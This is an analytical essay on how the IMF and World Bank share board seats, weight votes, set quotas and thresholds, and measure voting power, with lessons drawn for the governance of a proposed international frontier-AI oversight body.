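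The argument works well for Spain but much less well for Belgium. Belgium had 41% of its group's votes, while its largest borrowing partners, Hungary and Turkey, each had about 9%. In the Dutch group, the Netherlands had 49% and Ukraine 13%, so the Dutch director faced a stronger borrower, even relative to the Netherlands' own share. Belgium's sympathy for borrowers must have had some other source, possibly its group's much larger debt to the IMF, which equaled 148% of the group's quotas, compared with 12% for the Dutch group and 16% for the Swiss.

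The evidence is also thin. The study covers four groups and relies on impressions, because the Fund kept its records of board positions closed for at least five years. It gives a reason to think that middle-sized borrowers such as Mexico do better in a group with no dominant member, but it cannot show that a small country such as Honduras, with under 2% of the votes in Spain's group, did better too.

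Small members probably gain more from regular consultation. At the IMF, the Nordic-Baltic director's government sent draft positions to the other seven governments for comment before important decisions. This takes staff, and about 40 officials across the eight countries worked on IMF business, whereas most developing countries had nobody assigned to it full time.

### A third seat for sub-Saharan Africa

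The African groups shared the seat most fairly but gave each country very little of the director's time. Woods and Lombardi estimated that the director for the 24-member group could face 42 missions a year to review loans, on top of annual economic consultations and debt relief cases. They assumed all 21 of the group's poorest members had loan programmes. But they counted only 11 members with programmes, which would mean about 22 missions, still a heavy load for one office. In 2003 the board had given the African directors extra advisers.

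Since 1980, the Fund's election rules have let any governor ask for a review of the result. This was mainly in case Africa ended up with fewer than two directors and one person had to represent a very large number of countries. Adding a seat after such a review would require 85% of the vote.

In July 2024 the governors approved a 25th seat by more than that majority, the board's first expansion since 1992. In the election that October, 45 sub-Saharan countries moved from two groups into three, according to Business Today's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. Wautabouna Ouattara of Ivory Coast became the region's third director, as MyJoyOnline reports. The average African group shrank from 22.5 countries to 15. The other 22 directors represent an average of between six and seven countries each, so an African director still serves more than twice as many governments.

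Woods and Lombardi had instead argued for spreading the members evenly across the 19 elected seats of their time, which would have created groups of about nine without enlarging the board. A few African countries have joined other groups, as Cabo Verde did with Brazil's. But group membership is voluntary, and nobody can order a director who represents four countries to take on five more. Adding a seat left every other group unchanged, which probably explains why it won such broad support.

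The main complaint now is that three African directors share the votes that two used to cast, because a new seat does not change any country's quota. In Woods and Lombardi's data, the two African groups together had 4.4% of the total vote, which would give three directors less than 1.5% each. That is below the 2% floor in the 2022 rules, so the new seat could be vulnerable in a contested election.

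The G-24 (2024), a group of developing countries, supported the seat as a way to strengthen Africa's voice and reduce the workload, but also asked for changes to bring more people from under-represented regions into top posts. The Fund's ministerial committee welcomed the seat that October and said that realigning quota shares was urgent (IMF, 2024). In April 2026 the quota formula still dated from 2008, and members were working on a new one (IMF, 2026).

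### Sharing the seat or keeping an experienced director

Countries in smaller groups also wait less time for their turn in the seat. If 24 countries take four-year turns, a full round lasts 96 years. With 15 countries it lasts 60 years, or 30 if each turn is two years. Governments have good reason to care about the wait, because holding the seat may affect how much a country can borrow.

A group that does not rotate can keep a good director for much longer. Brazil's director served for about 30 years, until 1998. Iran's had served for about 14 years when Woods and Lombardi wrote, which made him the longest-serving member of the board. Such a director benefits the whole group by knowing the staff, remembering earlier decisions and having seniority over colleagues. But long tenure also strengthens the country that holds the seat. After 30 years, the other members may have few officials who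 know how the institution works.

Many groups compromise by having people serve as alternate before they become director. When Alhosani took over the Arab seat, he had been alternate since 2021. Christoph Baumann-Kesten became the Swiss-led group's director the same month, after two years as alternate. This arrangement has no drawback for the group as long as its members can agree on the succession.

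On a frontier AI board, the director would also have to follow technical evaluations of models that companies replace within months. Thirty years' experience would help with procedure but much less with these evaluations. A group might therefore do better to rotate the director and keep a few technical advisers for longer, whichever country held the seat. But groups use advisers' posts to compensate the members still waiting for their turn.

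## How votes are weighted and what small states get

A country that shares a director needs votes for two reasons. They add to the total its director brings to the board, and they give the country weight inside its own group. An organisation that combines basic votes with weighted ones gives each member

share of votes = b ÷ N + (1 − b) × s

where b is the fraction of all votes that members divide equally, N is the number of members, and s is the member's share of whatever the organisation uses to measure size. If b is 100%, every state has the same vote, as in the UN General Assembly. If b is zero, size decides everything. The IMF's treaty sets b at 5.502%, in an amendment that the Parliament of Australia reprints. The Fund has 191 members, and s is a member's share of all quotas.

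### Nauru and the United States

An IMF member's quota is an amount of money in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. It sets the most the member must pay in and how much it can borrow, and every 100,000 SDRs of quota gives the member one vote (Merling 2023). An SDR was worth $1.30 in December 2024, so a vote corresponds to about $130,000 of quota.

IMF members held a total of 5,041,052 votes at the end of April 2025 (IMF, 2025). The 191 members share 5.502% of these equally as basic votes, which gives each about 1,452. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, gets 28 more for its quota of 2.8 million SDRs.

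| | Nauru | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Quota votes | 28 | 829,942 |
| Total | 1,480 | 831,394 |
| Share of all votes | 0.029% | 16.49% |

Basic votes therefore make up 98% of Nauru's total. The United States has nearly 30,000 times as many quota votes as Nauru, but only 562 times as many votes overall.

If the Fund doubled every member's basic votes and left quotas unchanged, Nauru would have 2,932 votes, or 0.055% of the new total. The United States would still have 15.7%. Nauru's share of the votes in its 15-member group would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%, while South Korea and Australia together would still have almost three quarters. At present, Nauru and eight other small Pacific island states in the group have 14,011 votes in total, 38 more than New Zealand.

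Doubling would do more for a large bloc of poor countries. It would raise the combined vote share of the 45 sub-Saharan states behind the three African directors from 4.6% to 5.6%. That gain is worth having, but it depends on all 45 acting together, and no single country would notice much difference.

### What goes into a quota

The IMF has a formula for what each member's quota share ought to be:

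calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total, and the Fund rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) defines the terms:

- GDP is a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Raising the second percentage would help India and China.
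- Openness adds up a year's payments to and receipts from other countries for goods, services, income and transfers. It favours places that a lot of money passes through, which is probably one reason why Luxembourg has more votes than Bangladesh.
- Variability is the standard deviation of current receipts and net capital flows. It serves as a rough sign that a country might need to borrow.
- Reserves are a twelve-month average of the country's foreign currency and gold.

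A hypothetical country with 2% of world GDP, 3% of openness, 4% of variability and 1% of reserves would score 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.05, or 2.55%, before the exponent is applied. The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the gap between large and small countries. A country that scores 2,000 times as much as another gets about 1,370 times the calculated quota.

Hardly any country's actual IMF quota matches the one the formula gives. Murilo Portugal, then an IMF director, explained why in *Improving IMF Governance and Increasing the Influence of Developing Countries* (Portugal 2005). The Fund reviews quotas every five years, and when it raises them, it distributes part of the increase in proportion to existing quotas and only the rest according to the formula. By 2005, the part based on existing quotas had averaged about 70% of the increase.

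Suppose a country has 2% of quotas, the formula gives it 4%, and the Fund raises total quotas by half. If 70% of the increase is distributed in proportion to existing quotas and 30% according to the formula, the country's share would rise to 2.2%. Closing the gap would take many more reviews.

Members must also consent to any change in their own quotas, a rule that dates from the Fund's original Articles (text on govinfo). A country that has become relatively poorer can therefore keep its quota in SDRs, and its share falls only if other members' quotas grow. In April 2025 Japan had 6.14% of the votes and China 6.08%, although China's economy was more than four times as large.

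### How basic votes shrank and partly recovered

The founders gave every member a fixed 250 basic votes. According to Portugal, these made up 11.3% of the total at the start and peaked at 15.6% in 1958, when new members were joining faster than quotas were growing. Repeated quota increases then added weighted votes while the 250 stayed the same. By 2005 basic votes had fallen to about 2% of the total, which reduced small states' voting power without anyone having to vote for it.

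In 2008 the Fund's governors approved an amendment that replaced the fixed 250 basic votes per member with a percentage of all votes. The IMF said the purpose was to keep the ratio of basic votes to all votes constant. A later reform doubled total quotas. If each member still had 250 basic votes, basic votes would now be about 1% of the total, and Nauru would have 278 votes instead of 1,480.

Small states as a group still have very little voting power. Fifty-one members now get more than half their votes from basic votes, up from 25 in 2005. Together they hold 103,868 votes, slightly more than Saudi Arabia alone.

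A return to the 1958 proportion would give Nauru 0.08% of the vote, which is still close to nothing. But it would also reduce the United States to about 14.8%, just too little to block decisions that need an 85% majority. The United States therefore has a strong reason to oppose raising basic votes above about 14% of the total, even though no small state would gain much. The drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar resistance wherever a modest change in basic votes would take away a great power's ability to block decisions.

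### A review that leaves every share alone

In December 2023 the Fund's governors concluded the 16th General Review of Quotas by approving a 50% increase in every member's quota. Governors with nearly 93% of the votes were in favour, according to The Business Standard's *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes*. Because the increase is proportional, no member's share changes. Nauru would have about 2,220 votes but still 0.029% of the total.

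Even this increase has proved hard to carry out. It was due to take effect by November 2024, but in August 2026 the board moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November 2026, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026). Members with at least 85% of quotas must consent. The United States has 17.4%, so the other 190 members cannot reach 85% without it, and the US government needs approval from Congress. In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Fund already had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

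The delay also holds up any change in shares. The 17th review cannot finish until Congress approves the 16th, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the 17th review in 2028 and call it the first opportunity since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. In April 2026 ministers endorsed guiding principles for quota reform.

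The World Bank has also struggled to realign its shareholdings. Its latest review ended in April 2026 without a change, and the Bank will next try in 2030. Vestergaarde and Wade interviewed directors and staff about the Bank's rounds of reform since 2008. They conclude that technical proposals for self-updating formulas repeatedly met US resistance to more votes for China and European reluctance to give up seats.

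An AI body could not work with voting weights that are twenty years out of date, because a country's share of the world's AI chips can change a lot in two or three years. If the founders want votes to follow a measure that changes this fast, they should write automatic recalculation into the treaty before anyone knows who will lose by it. The IMF's reform of basic votes is encouraging because their percentage of total votes has held through a doubling of quotas without another negotiation.

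### What could replace economic size

Some organisations charge members according to a measure related to the organisation's work. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, gives two examples. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade. These measures determine what members pay, not how many votes they get, but a body could use the same number for both, as the IMF does.

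For some measures, we can calculate the votes a few countries would get if votes followed that measure alone. The IMF row shows actual votes, including basic votes, and the population figures are approximate.

| Votes follow | United States | China | India | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for 191 members | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| IMF rules, April 2025 | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.029% |
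| UN regular budget scale | 22% | 20% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | 0.00015% |

**Computing capacity** is the measure closest to what a frontier AI body would oversee. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of the power it uses. It is harder to decide which country the chips should count towards. If an American company runs a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, votes could go to the country where the chips sit or to the country where the owner has its headquarters. National totals can mislead, as they do in shipping, where Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have enormous fleets on paper because owners register ships there for convenience. A government that wanted votes could offer data centres cheap land and power, but might never have real control over what ran in them.

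Weighting votes by computing capacity would also reward the activity the body exists to restrain. A state that limited its data centres for safety reasons would lose votes to one that did not. The states with the most to lose from a worldwide cap on computing capacity would hold most of the votes on it.

One advantage of the measure is that it could partly offset states' incentive to hide chips they expect to be limited. If the body counted only capacity that its inspectors had verified, states would have to disclose their chips to gain votes for them. Charging members by the same measure would discourage them from exaggerating their capacity. But a vote or two is unlikely to persuade a government to reveal a secret military cluster.

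**The number of frontier developers** a country hosts depends on where the body draws the line, and a small change in the threshold could remove a country's only company. Curl put the number of companies with the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models) at about 45 in 2024. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, so both governments could claim it. A company could also raise its country's count by splitting in two. Weighting votes by this number would give almost all of them to the United States and China and leave most states with only their basic votes.

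**Budget contributions** are simple to measure because the organisation keeps the accounts, but weighting votes by them would make influence cheap. Curl estimates that an AI body enforcing standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. If it cost $100 million and votes were proportional to payments, a tenth of the votes would cost $10 million a year, about the price of 320 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. Any rich government could afford that, and a company might quietly pay it for a poor one.

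A treaty could prevent this by counting only the contributions it requires and ignoring voluntary ones. Finance ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies want that rule for IMF quotas and votes, according to Rediff's *BRICS finance chiefs push for greater emerging market representation in IMF* (2026). But required contributions also need a formula, and states would still argue about size when setting it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, avoids the problem by giving each member one vote regardless of what it pays.

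**Population** is the hardest measure to manipulate, since censuses are slow and it is difficult to inflate the count by much. It gives each person equal weight, and India would gain more from it than almost any other state. It does not help very small states. Nauru's share would be only about a quarter of its share of IMF quotas, so it would depend on basic votes even more than it does now. The United States would have about 4% and seems very unlikely to accept that without a veto.

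The moral case for weighting votes by **exposure to harm** is the strongest, but the data are the worst. The IMF's variability term is a modest precedent, since it gives weight to countries that may get into trouble. But statisticians can record how a country's receipts fluctuate, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate each country's risk. Counting past incidents would reward governments that have poor security or report the most incidents. Counting dependence on digital systems would mostly favour rich countries, although a poor country with one badly protected hospital network may suffer more from an attack.

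Exposure to the worst harms may not need its own measure. A pandemic designed with AI's help, or a system that nobody can control, would expose nearly everyone, so a fair index of exposure would look much like population. For smaller harms, countries would argue over the index for years.

### Whether AI votes should have weights at all

The IMF gives more votes to the creditor countries that provide most of its resources. Portugal argues that this gives them the confidence to commit money. The Fund's conditions fall mostly on borrowers, who have fewer votes. In an AI body that weighted votes by computing capacity, the countries with the most votes would be the ones under supervision, so the argument for favoring creditors does not apply to AI as it stands.

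A different argument for weighted votes does carry over. Giving more weight to the countries that must act on a decision is a reasonable way to connect votes with responsibility. Most of the regulating would fall to the United States and China, and under equal votes, states that host no developers could impose it with almost no burden on themselves. Those states might also represent few people, since the smaller half of the UN's members have less than a tenth of the world's population. Even under the IMF's weighted voting, Nauru has a vote for every eight inhabitants and India has one for about every 11,000.

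Weighted votes may also persuade powerful states to join. Forethought suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the deep seabed, lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted votes. That explains at most part of the absence, since the Senate has still not approved the treaty even though a 1994 revision guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is better evidence that states will accept small weights, because the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined with about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought wonders, though, whether states tolerate weighting mainly in bodies that lend money or depend on large contributions, and an AI overseer might do neither.

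The first argument for equal votes is sovereignty. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and a government can fairly ask why it should accept rules that others can change without its consent. The stronger argument, at least for AI, is that countries that don't build frontier models are still exposed to their risks. Barbados trains no such models and earns almost nothing from them, but an AI system that attacked banks or hospitals could harm it as easily as the country that built the system. If votes were proportional to computing capacity, Barbados would have almost no say over risks that other countries create.

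Forethought lists lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting, though its note is a rough survey that draws partly on conversations with language models. That risk is at least plausible for an AI body. Borrowers obey the IMF because they need its money, but an AI body would have no loans to withhold. A small state that felt ignored could enforce the rules badly, and developers looking for lenient enforcement might then move there.

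Some organisations have compromised by dividing the votes between two groups of members. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the part of the World Bank Group that insures foreign investors against political risk, adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. An AI body could split its votes equally between countries that host frontier developers and countries that do not, and choose any weighting within each half. The dividing line would be awkward, because a country would change sides as soon as its first frontier company opened.

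A simpler compromise is to raise b. Suppose one country had 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in a body of 193 members. With basic votes at the IMF's 5.5%, that country would have almost 57% of the vote and could pass ordinary decisions alone. With basic votes at 17%, it would fall just below half and would need at least one partner. With basic votes at 50%, its share of the vote would be 30%, while 180 states with no such capacity would together have nearly 47%. The choice of measure matters a great deal for India or Brazil, but a country like Barbados or Nauru scores close to zero on every measure and would do better to negotiate for a higher b.

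## How one director casts the votes of many countries

At the IMF and the World Bank, a director who represents a group of countries casts all of their votes the same way, even when the countries disagree. This rule is called the unit vote. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the treaty behind the World Bank's main lending arm, require that a director's votes "be cast as a unit". The IMF (2012) kept the same words when it amended its own treaty's rules on the board.

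Canada and Ireland share a director at the IMF. Canada has 111,691 votes and Ireland has 35,951 (Petróczy, 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). If Canada supports a loan, Ireland opposes it, and the director votes yes, Ireland's votes count in favour of the loan. The margin is then 71,902 votes wider than if the two countries had voted separately, because Ireland's votes are added to the yes side and are also missing from the no side.

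A director with a divided group could abstain, since the treaty entitles directors to cast their votes but does not oblige them to. Ordinary decisions, including loans, need a majority of the votes cast, so an abstention only reduces the number of votes counted. Some other decisions need 70% or 85% of all the votes in the institution, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote, as Mountford (2008) points out in *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund*. Abstaining on these decisions therefore helps the countries that oppose them, even if the director wants to stay neutral.

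The director can also state the disagreement. IMF directors circulate written statements, known as grays, before many meetings. In 2005 they wrote 3,948, about 14 per agenda item, up from three or four in 1999. After the discussion, the chair delivers a summing up, which usually mentions minority views and, for many types of discussion, has the legal force of a decision. Directors can challenge its wording, but the chair makes the final decision. Ireland's objection would therefore appear in the summing up only if its director chose to raise it and the chair agreed to include it.

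The Fund's ministerial advisory committee, which does not vote, has a stricter rule. If its members disagree, the chairman must report all the views to the governors and say who held each one. An AI board could copy this rule whatever voting rules it chose.

Formal votes are rare at the IMF. The chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting", although any director can demand a vote. According to Mountford, the directors and the chair know how a vote on a special-majority decision would turn out, and the Fund's secretary keeps an informal count. The unit vote therefore matters even without a formal vote, because Ireland's 35,951 votes are counted for whichever side its director takes.

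### Banks that allow split votes

Some development banks let a director cast each country's votes separately. Martinez-Diaz (2008), in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, compared the IMF with eleven other organisations and found this rule at the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. At the African and Inter-American development banks, as at the World Bank, a director had to cast all the countries' votes as a single unit.

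Under the EBRD's rule, the director for Canada and Ireland could cast Canada's 111,691 votes in favour and Ireland's 35,951 against. One director would still speak for both countries in the debate, but the count would record each country's position.

The EBRD lets directors split their votes and the IMF does not, even though the IMF's groups are larger and so have more to disagree about. In Martinez-Diaz's data, the EBRD's shared seats averaged 3.7 countries each, while the IMF's averaged 10.9. The difference in rules may simply reflect age, because the IMF and the World Bank wrote theirs in the 1940s.

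It is hard to tell how much difference splitting has made. The boards of these banks also work by consensus and seldom vote, so directors rarely have occasion to split their votes. Splitting probably matters mainly because of what it lets a small country threaten to do.

### When a country's votes count for nothing

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence, both inside a group and on a board. The most common alternative measure is the Banzhaf index. To calculate it, list every possible coalition, meaning every set of voters who might vote yes together. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Then

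Banzhaf index of a voter = number of coalitions in which it is critical ÷ the sum of these numbers for all voters

In a group of three countries with 6, 3 and 2 votes that decides by majority, 6 of the 11 votes are enough to win. The largest country therefore wins alone, and no coalition wins without it. It is critical in all four winning coalitions (alone, with either partner, and with both), while its partners are never critical, so its index is 100% and theirs are zero. If the group's director has a unit vote, the director always casts the partners' five votes as the largest country wants.

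Now move one vote from the largest country to the next, so that they have 5, 4 and 2. No country can win alone any more, but any two can:

| Who votes yes | Votes | Critical countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | Both |
| 5 and 2 | 7 | Both |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | Both |
| All three | 11 | None |

Each country is critical twice, so each has an index of one third. The smallest country still has 2 votes, but it now has as much power as each of the others, when before it had none.

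In 2006 a single country had more than half of the votes in five of the IMF's 16 shared constituencies, according to figures Martinez-Diaz collected. These were the groups led by India, Canada, Italy, Brazil and Switzerland. If these groups had decided their positions by weighted majority, their other 35 members would have had no power over the outcome.

The Spanish group looked more like the 5–4–2 example. Spain had 33% of its votes, Venezuela 29% and Mexico 28%, so any two of them made a majority and the three had equal power. The five Central American members shared the remaining 10%. Even if all five sided with Spain, the six would have only 43%, so the five could never change the result.

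The treaty does not specify how groups reach a position, and many of them probably negotiate until every member can accept the result. A group could also agree to give each member one vote when it instructs its director. In the 6–3–2 group, that would allow the two smaller countries to outvote the largest and decide how all 11 votes are cast. A country with 80% of its group's votes seems to have little reason to agree to this unless it needs partners to reach the minimum for a seat.

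### How the threshold changes power in the plenary

Petróczy, an economist at Hungary's central bank, calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, where each country votes for itself. She took the current voting weights from the Fund's website and tried every threshold from 50% to 87%. The 191 countries can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, too many to list individually, so she used an algorithm that gets the exact counts without listing them.

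| Country | Banzhaf index at a 50% threshold | Banzhaf index at an 85% threshold | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Mexico | 1.66% | 2.33% | 1.80% |
| Barbados | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Nauru | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

With a simple majority, the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less. The United States has so many more votes than any other member that it can turn a very large number of losing coalitions into winning ones. With an 85% threshold, its voting power index falls to the same level as Japan's and China's. Nearly everyone has to agree to reach that threshold, so most winning coalitions pass it narrowly and would lose if any one of their larger members left.

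The United States remains powerful when the threshold is 85% because it can block a decision alone, which Japan cannot do. The index does not reflect this difference because it only counts how often each country is critical, and in narrow wins Japan is critical almost as often as the United States.

Voting power matches vote share most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on how the gap is measured. At 58%, the US power index is 16.93%, very near its share of the votes. Japan has the largest relative mismatch of the 191 members, at under 3%. Petróczy argues that thresholds deserve attention in negotiations because they are easier to change than weights. If the founders of an AI body could not agree to reduce a great power's votes, they could still reduce its advantage by requiring slightly more than a simple majority.

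This would make decisions harder to reach. About half of all possible coalitions win at a threshold just over 50%, but only 26% win at 58% and 23% at 59%. The change would also barely affect small countries, since Nauru's index is a few hundredths of a percent at either threshold in the table.

### How sharing directors changes power

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) compares each country's power in the plenary with its power on the board. It treats constituencies as "a priori unions", meaning groups that exist before the bargaining starts.

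The Felsenthal index is based only on the winning coalitions with the fewest members, on the reasoning that countries prefer to share the gains from winning with as few others as possible. It treats these coalitions as equally likely and divides the power in each one equally among its members. A country that is in none of them scores zero.

For the board, they added another step. They first looked for the smallest coalitions of directors that could win a vote. Then, for each director in a coalition, they looked for the smallest number of countries in that director's constituency whose votes the coalition needed. If it needed only part of a constituency's votes, the power went to the smallest group of countries that could supply them.

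The data are from March 2025 and cover 188 members. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela are missing because the Fund had suspended dealings with them over the recognition of their governments. With a 50% threshold, the results were:

| | Plenary | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 188 countries | 25 directors |
| Smallest number of voters that can win | 9 | 7 |
| Countries with any power | 77 | 38 |
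| Share of power held by the top six countries | 66% | 64.3% |

On these figures, moving decisions from the plenary to the board halves the number of countries with any power. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom have the highest scores in both bodies. Their scores are close together in the plenary, but on the board the first four score nearly four times as high as France and the United Kingdom. Those two probably fall behind because some groups of smaller countries bring more votes to the board than either of them does alone.

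However, the figure of 77 does not fit the vote totals. The eight largest members have 47.7% of all votes, or about 48.2% excluding the three absent countries. A ninth country would need almost 2% to complete a majority, and fewer than 20 countries have that many votes. The country ranked 77th has only about 0.2%, so no majority of nine could include it. The true number of countries with any power on this index must be much lower. The board figures come from the same exercise and may be wrong too, so the table is at best a rough guide.

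The method is also a poor fit for the IMF. It places Spain, Mexico, Colombia and Guatemala among the ten most powerful countries on the board, although Guatemala ranks only 83rd by votes. Guatemala does well because the method measures power by which members of a constituency a winning coalition needs, as though some members could join and the rest stay out. The EBRD allows this, but the IMF's unit vote forbids it. Under a unit vote, power inside a group belongs to whoever can decide how the director votes. If the Spanish group as it stood in 2006 had decided by weighted majority, Guatemala could never have changed the result.

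### What the indices leave out

The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. This can produce strange results when one voter is much larger than the rest. On a hypothetical AI board where one country has 40% of the votes and 24 directors have 2.5% each, the large country's Banzhaf index under a simple majority is 98.5%. If the other directors tossed coins, about half would vote each way, and the large country would decide almost every time. But if 21 of them agreed, they could outvote it.

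Real governments vote in blocs. The United States and the European Union both objected to November's UN draft resolution on AI, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Petróczy describes earlier work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who estimated which IMF members would want to cooperate from their economic ties and how near they are to each other. By their estimates, the Dutch-led constituency was more powerful than the United States at an 85% threshold. This result is very different from the usual view, and it depends on estimates of friendship that people could reasonably dispute.

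Estimates of power on the same board can also differ greatly depending on the index used. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join one at a time in random order. Petróczy considers a voter with 20% of the votes facing 200 small voters who share the rest equally. With a 50% threshold, the large voter has 97.7% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 24.9% on the Shapley–Shubik index. She prefers Banzhaf for the IMF because a study by Dennis Leech found that Shapley–Shubik tends to understate the influence of the largest member in bodies like this.

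Neither index is much use for analysing a meeting where nobody votes. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues acknowledge that informal consensus is hard to model. A well-prepared, well-liked director with few votes can still shift a discussion, and a chair who wants broad agreement may wait for a small group to agree even if it could easily be outvoted.

The indices are more useful for finding countries that have no leverage. If a country cannot change the result under any combination of votes, its partners can ignore it once discussion ends. This is clear in the 6–3–2 group even without assuming that countries vote at random.

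### Whether an AI board should allow splitting

A unit vote gives the countries in a group a reason to settle their differences before the meeting. If the director can split the votes, each government can send its own instructions and has no need to persuade its partners. A group that votes together also has more influence on the result. If countries with 2.5% of the vote say yes and their partners with 2% say no, the group moves the margin by only 0.5 points, compared with 4.5 points if they agree. The board can also strike deals more quickly when each of its 25 directors brings one position instead of several.

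There is little direct evidence that unit votes produce compromise. The Nordic and Baltic countries consult each other on draft positions before important IMF decisions, but they might do so under any voting rule. And a country with 80% of its group's votes can get its way without compromising.

Allowing a director to split the constituency's votes protects member countries from having their votes cast for decisions they oppose. This would matter more in an AI body than it does at the IMF. Most IMF loan decisions require only that a country like Ireland provide its share of the money, but a decision to cap the computing power used for training models would require every member to enforce the cap at home. A government that opposed the cap would have trouble defending it to its own parliament if its votes had been recorded in favour.

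Split votes would also make it easier to form groups. A country close to the United States and a country close to China might be happy to share a director and technical staff, but with a unit vote, their director would have to abstain or take a side whenever the two powers disagreed.

But splitting does not always give small countries more power. If every director cast each country's votes separately, countries would have the same power as in a plenary, where Nauru has 0.03%. In the 5–4–2 group, the smallest country does much better under a unit vote, because it decides where all 11 votes go when its two partners disagree. With split votes, it controls only its own 2. In the 6–3–2 group, it controls nothing under a unit vote, so it would be better off casting its 2 votes separately. A small country should therefore find out how evenly votes are spread in its likely group before taking a position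 on the rule.

If a treaty merely permits directors to split their votes, a director from the dominant country can decline to do so. Small countries would be safer if the treaty required the director to cast a country's votes separately whenever that country asked. But any country on the losing side could then ask every time, and the group would have no reason to compromise. A reasonable middle course would be to restrict this right to decisions that countries must enforce at home, such as limits on training, and to keep the unit vote for budgets and appointments.

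## Majorities, vetoes and double majorities

The number of votes a board requires for a decision also determines who can block it. If a decision needs 85% of all votes, for example, anyone who holds more than 15% can stop it.

Amending the IMF's treaty requires 85% of the votes, so a member with more than 15% can block an amendment alone. Only the United States, with 16.49%, has that veto, which the treaty doesn't mention. Japan, China and India together have 14.85% and would need another partner to block an amendment. The threshold was originally 80%, and members raised it to 85% in 1978, when the American share was falling towards 20%.

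Most IMF decisions need far less than 85% of the vote. The table draws on an IMF list of special majorities (2016) and the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025).

| Majority needed | Typical decisions | Share that can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes cast | Loans to individual countries, most daily business | Half of the votes cast |
| 70% of all votes | Interest rates on loans, extra time to repay, suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% |
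| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating new SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member, amending the treaty | More than 15% |

No single member can block a 70% decision. Even the United States, Japan and China together have only 28.71% of the votes. The United States can veto decisions about the Fund's structure, but the Fund's most urgent decisions, loans to countries in crisis, are in the top row, where even a large member needs allies to block them.

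That veto has still caused long delays. In December 2010 the governors adopted an amendment to make the whole board elected, along with a large quota increase. For the amendment to take effect, 113 of the 189 members, with 85% of the votes, had to accept it. The US government struggled for five years to approve the package, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Congress finally agreed in December 2015, and the amendment took effect less than six weeks later. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* shows that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it by then. The quota increase that has needed congressional approval since 2023 would leave the American veto intact.

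A high threshold is also a clumsy way to give more than one great power a veto. Suppose an AI body used the IMF's voting weights and its founders wanted China to have a veto as well as the United States. The threshold would have to exceed 93.92%, which would also give Japan a veto and let many small coalitions block any decision. If the founders want exactly two vetoes, they would do less damage by naming the two countries in the treaty, as the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council.

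### Consensus with the votes in mind

Since 1946 the chair of the IMF's board has usually judged the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a formal vote. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* defines this as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry the question if the board voted. The chair therefore looks for agreement while also counting votes.

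In the written summary of each discussion, "a few" directors means two to four, "some" means five or six, "many" means ten to fifteen, and "most" means fifteen or more. "Directors" with no qualifier means the proposal would pass comfortably and nearly everyone can accept it.

Phrases such as "most directors" refer to the number of directors, but the decision depends on votes. The fifteen directors with the fewest votes together hold only about two fifths of the total, so "most directors" could be on the losing side. In such cases the chair can use other phrases, such as "a majority of the Board", which refer to voting strength.

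A small country's objection may barely appear in these summaries. *Summarizing the Views of the IMF Executive Board*, a background study for the IMF's evaluation office, concluded that the process worked well overall but that the summaries reported minority views inconsistently.

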